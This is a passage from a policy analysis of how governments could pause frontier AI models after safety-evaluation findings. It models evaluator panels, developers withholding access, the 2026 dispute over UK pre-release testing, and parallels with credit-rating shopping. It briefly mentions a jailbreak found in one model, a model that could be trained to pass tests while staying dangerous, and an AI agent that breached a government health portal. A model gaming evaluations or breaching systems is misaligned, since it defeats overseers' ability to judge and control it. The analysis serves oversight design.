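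A credibility test might have prevented the pause or shortened it considerably. Anthropic said on 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, that publicly available models could find the same flaws. A reviewer with the Amazon report and access to a few of those models could have checked this within days. For findings about safeguards, the test should therefore compare the finding with what people can already get elsewhere.

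Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easy they are to find. Governments could use these criteria too, but the companies drafting them would then be setting the standard for judging findings against their own products.

A rule that covered safeguards could also have paused Fable 5 earlier and for a better reason. Before the release, AISI had a working jailbreak and an unfinished test. If it had filed an early finding then, it would have had 30 days to find out whether its method worked on complete attacks, and customers would not have lost a model they had just started using. But AISI might well not have filed, since it warned against reading its interim results as a measure of how robust the safeguards were.

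The American letter imposed the pause "until further notice", so Anthropic had to negotiate to have it lifted. By the end of June it had promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic says some of this continued existing work, and some may be good policy, but little of it was necessary to fix one jailbreak. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A government has less bargaining power if a pause lapses after 30 days unless somebody replicates the finding.

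Anthropic said governments should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Six days after the order, the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Liccardo questioned the new use of export law.

### Repairing a model or hiding the evidence

If one finding can trigger a pause, a developer has a strong reason to look for problems before the evaluators do. Under the two-stage rule, a dangerous model is paused for 179 days on average and a harmless one for 10. If each day of the pause costs the developer $20 million, removing the dangerous ability before testing saves it about $3.4 billion. Alaga and Schuett expect a further benefit from pauses that cover every developer, because each would then want its rivals' models to pass and might share its safety research with them.

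A developer can save almost as much by hiding evidence. If it lets only one of the five evaluators test a dangerous model, no second finding is possible, and the average pause falls from 179 days to 24. That saves $3.1 billion without any repair. The developer then has less reason to repair the model, because doing so would save only $450 million. If testing is voluntary, limiting access in this way breaks no rule. Anthropic later kept Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although its reasons may have been unrelated to the risk of a pause. The simplest countermeasure is not to run the 30-day clock until a second evaluator has had the same access as the first.

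A developer might also train its model to pass the test while the danger remains. Private test questions make this harder, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, but the credibility test favors disclosure, since the developer can't fix or contest a result it hasn't seen. On 12 June Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Evaluators could show the developer the full evidence after filing a finding, then retest with new questions.

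Some of the best evidence comes from outsiders whom the developer invites to look for problems. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also launched a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in the model. If any such report could stop a model for a month, a company's lawyers would have good reason to close the programme or bind its participants to secrecy. To avoid this, the panel could give a developer that reports a problem itself a short period, perhaps a week, to fix it before an evaluator can base a finding on the report. For the most severe problems, the developer would have to restrict access during that period.

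## Who gets to test the model, and how a missing verdict counts

All four rules depend on which evaluators get to test the model, so whoever controls access can settle the outcome before testing begins. If only the British evaluator would find a crossing, denying it access prevents that finding under the strictest-finding and single-finding rules. If the British and European evaluators would both find a crossing and the American would not, excluding the British evaluator leaves a tie, so there is no majority for a crossing. Under the home-country rule, foreign evaluators have no vote, but they can't build an objection without access.

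### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Kelly reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic's announcement also limited access to American organisations. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it excluded the institute.

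The White House's part in the dispute is less certain. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until after a US review. According to CNA, Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The White House probably did make the request, since there are sources for it in both governments, but nobody has published its terms.

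On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

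Narayan confirmed on the record the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reports. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since 1 September. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes that to the White House request too, but Anthropic has not confirmed the link. The senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier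 model". At about the same time, the British institute nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. That test fits a policy of American review first if the Americans had finished with Astra early enough.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of OpenAI's newer models with their cyber safeguards turned off. This shows that the institute had deep access to the models, though not necessarily before their release. Neither Anthropic nor the institute is known to have announced that the institute received Mythos 5.1. Britain still has no legal power to demand a model. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute an extra £120 million in October. That money can pay for staff and computers but doesn't give the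 institute a right of access.

The stated reason for the American request was to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable because a model that finds software flaws could expose weaknesses in American agencies, which would want to repair them before even an ally could see them. The day before Politico's report, Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Each additional tester also increases the risk of a leak.

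But the security argument supports a short delay more than it supports keeping an ally out until after release. Keeping the British institute out could also hurt the United States, because the institute might find dangers that American testers miss. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, says the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The senior official also justified the review by saying "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A government that thinks this way could restrict access again when a foreign finding threatens one of its companies.

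### What a developer gains from a smaller panel

When one finding is enough to pause a model, each additional evaluator makes a pause more likely. With n independent evaluators and the earlier error rates, the probability of a pause is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for a harmless model and 1 − 0.2ⁿ for a dangerous one. The last two columns show the opposite rule, under which one clearance is enough for release.

| Evaluators | One finding pauses: harmless model paused | One finding pauses: dangerous model paused | One clearance releases: harmless model released | One clearance releases: dangerous model released |
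|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 95% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 99.2% | 99.99% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 99.97% | Almost 100% | 67% |

At the earlier cost of $20 million a day, a 180-day pause costs the developer $3.6 billion. If one evaluator's finding is enough to trigger the pause, cutting the panel from five evaluators to one saves the developer of a harmless model about $630 million on average, and the developer of a dangerous one about $720 million. An honest developer with a harmless model therefore has almost as much financial reason to keep evaluators out as a developer with a dangerous one.

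The public, unlike a developer, can benefit from a larger panel. If one model in ten is dangerous, going from one evaluator to three does more good than harm when a miss is at least 4.3 times as bad as a needless pause. Going from three to five is worthwhile only when a miss is at least 98 times as bad, because three independent evaluators already catch nearly every dangerous model. A developer that objects to a fourth and fifth evaluator may therefore have a point, but it would also benefit from a panel of fewer than three.

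If one clearance is enough, as in the polyarchy described earlier, the developer wants as many evaluators as possible.

Under majority rule, going from one evaluator to three cuts the chance of pausing a harmless model from 5% to 0.7% and raises the chance of catching a dangerous one from 80% to 90%. A developer that is confident its model is harmless should therefore welcome the larger panel, so refusing access is more suspicious under majority rule than under a rule that requires only one finding.

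### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed the choice of a certifier in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a sponsor wants users to adopt a product whose quality they can't judge themselves. The sponsor picks a certifier, which examines the product and decides whether to endorse it. Some certifiers are friendlier to the sponsor, meaning they give its profit more weight, and users know which ones. The sponsor's best choice is the friendliest certifier whose endorsement still persuades users. If the product looks weak from the start, the sponsor must choose a stricter certifier or offer users better terms.

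Suppose a product's benefit to users is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and +4. The average is −1, so nobody adopts the product without an endorsement. A strict certifier endorses only products that help users, which are 40% of the total. A more lenient certifier endorses every product with a benefit above −4. Those products have an average benefit of zero, which is just enough for users to adopt them. A sponsor who uses the lenient certifier therefore gets its product adopted 80% of the time, although half of the endorsed products leave users worse off.

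A developer choosing an evaluator faces less restraint than this sponsor. The sponsor's users can ignore a certifier they don't trust, but a legal clearance lets a developer release its model whatever the public thinks of the evaluator. Most of the people a biological weapon would kill are also not the developer's customers. The developer could therefore choose an evaluator that clears everything. It still faces some restraint if banks or foreign governments refuse to use a model that a respected institute hasn't tested.

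In the credit rating market, issuers of bonds and other debt choose and pay their raters. An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and publish only the best. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) compared mortgage-backed securities that had one rating with those that had several. Below the top grade, the securities with one rating later lost more, as one would expect if issuers had dropped the less favourable ratings.

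Raters can also lower their standards to keep customers. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt). Before April 2007, 91.2% of those rated AAA, the top grade, met only the agency's own default standard for the next grade down. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that AAA securities rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what simple shopping would produce. They also found that agencies raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

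The comparison with AI has limits. Governments fund their own institutes, so evaluators depend on developers for access to important models rather than for fees, though this could still make them reluctant to upset a developer. Lenient raters are also easier to expose than lenient evaluators, because investors eventually learn which borrowers default, while outsiders may never learn whether a model that an institute cleared had crossed the threshold.

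### Three evaluators, one shut out

Suppose a panel has three equally good evaluators and one is refused access to the model. The panel can count only the other two verdicts, count the missing one as "not crossed", or count it as "crossed". The table uses the earlier error rates and counts a tie as "not crossed".

| How the missing verdict counts | Strictest finding: false alarms | Strictest finding: misses | Majority: false alarms | Majority: misses |
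|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing: all three test | 14% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Ignored | 9.8% | 4% | 0.25% | 36% |
| Clearance | 9.8% | 4% | 0.25% | 36% |
| Adverse finding | 100% | 0% | 9.8% | 4% |

Ignoring the missing verdict and treating it as a clearance give the same results here, because either way a majority requires both remaining evaluators. The two methods differ on a panel of five with two members shut out. If the panel ignores the missing verdicts, two of the remaining three can pause the model, and the panel misses 10% of dangerous models. If the missing verdicts count as clearances, all three must agree, and the panel misses 49%.

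Either method rewards a developer for refusing access. Under majority rule on the panel of three, with the same $3.6 billion pause, shutting out one evaluator saves the developer of a dangerous model about $920 million on average. The developer of a harmless model saves about $17 million, which may not be worth the bad publicity. If refusal counted as an adverse finding, it would instead cost the developer of the dangerous model about $230 million and the developer of the harmless one about $325 million, so both would do better to let the evaluator in.

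Treating refused access as an adverse finding can punish the wrong party, however. If Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute because the American government wanted to review it first, a pause would penalise the company for complying, though it would also give American companies a reason to lobby Washington for faster reviews. Under the strictest-finding rule, any evaluator could easily veto a model by demanding access that no developer would grant and then calling the answer a refusal. The panel should ignore a missing verdict from an evaluator that lacks the staff to test a model, because nobody has refused it access.

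A better convention would hold back the release until the evaluator gets the access the agreement promises. The evaluator would then have a fixed time, say 30 days, to report, and the panel would ignore any later verdict. A home government could still review the model first, but doing so would delay its own company's release. At $20 million a day, a 17-day delay would cost the company $340 million. The developer would not face an adverse finding merely because someone else had refused to allow the test.

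The other two rules need separate provisions. Under the single-finding rule, an evaluator without access can't file a finding, so the same hold on release should apply until it has had a chance to test the model. Under the home-country rule, only a missing home verdict matters, because it leaves nobody to decide. The agreement would have to name a substitute evaluator, particularly for countries that have frontier developers but no official institute.

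### Fixed panels, access rights, shared logs and recusal

An agreement could name the panel's members and their deputies before training begins, so that the developer couldn't add a lenient evaluator or replace a strict one. But if the panel counts votes as a share of its full membership, every missing verdict has the same effect as a vote that the model has not crossed the threshold. Naming the panel in advance therefore helps only if its members are able to test the model.

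Voluntary promises have been unreliable. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a parliamentary committee found that the new British institute had been unable to access some developers' models, despite an agreement at the November 2023 summit. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in August 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law.

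A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would give the institute little leverage over models that are still being trained abroad or that developers use only internally. British law might also require a developer to share access when the United States has told it not to. Guaranteeing access therefore requires the developer's home state to promise not to obstruct foreign testers beyond a fixed review period.

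A developer can let evaluators test a model remotely, with its safeguards turned off, while keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers. If the home state won't allow that, its evaluator could share logs of its own tests, along with the prompts and grading code.

Logs contain sensitive information too. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information the two institutes hold by the risk of sharing it with the international network. Evaluation standards and software are safe to share by default. Detailed test methods need case-by-case decisions, because the prompts that bring out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. Results shared after release also need case-by-case decisions. Pre-release access and results shared before release are the most sensitive. The institutes should not share these with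 the whole network by default, but might share them with trusted allies.

Thurnherr would thus guard most closely the evidence that a panel needs before release. She argues that leaks could help rival companies and states, and that developers could stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much. An agreement could reduce these risks by letting named foreign staff read the logs in a secure room at the home institute. The foreign evaluators could also write some tests in advance for the home evaluator to run.

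Reading logs can expose faults in code and grading, but it is weaker than testing because logs can't show what the model would have done with a prompt nobody tried. If someone reading the home evaluator's logs noticed half of the crossings it missed, the two together would miss 10% of dangerous models, compared with 4% if the second evaluator ran its own independent tests. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could lead institutes to use the same methods, which would make their mistakes more alike.

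Recusal, where an evaluator with a conflict of interest steps aside, is a familiar practice for individuals. In September 2026 the MP Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to manage. Her letter concerned Matt Clifford, who was taking a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British research agency. An official with such a conflict can hand the work to a colleague, but a national institute has no one outside its government's influence to hand it to.

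Excluding the home evaluator from a panel of three reduces misses only if a single finding from the remaining two is enough. If the home evaluator stays and always clears its own country's models, majority rule requires both of the others to find a crossing, and the panel misses 36% of dangerous models. Excluding it but still requiring a majority gives the same result, because a majority of two is both. Accepting a single finding cuts misses to 4% but raises false alarms from 0.25% to 9.8%.

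Rivals have conflicts of interest too. If a panel of the United States, Britain and China made both the home country and its main rival step aside, Britain alone would judge every American or Chinese model. The panel would be no more accurate than a single evaluator. A government could also try to remove a strict evaluator by accusing it of a conflict. A narrower recusal rule would take away the home evaluator's vote but still require it to test the model and share its evidence, because it often has the best access.
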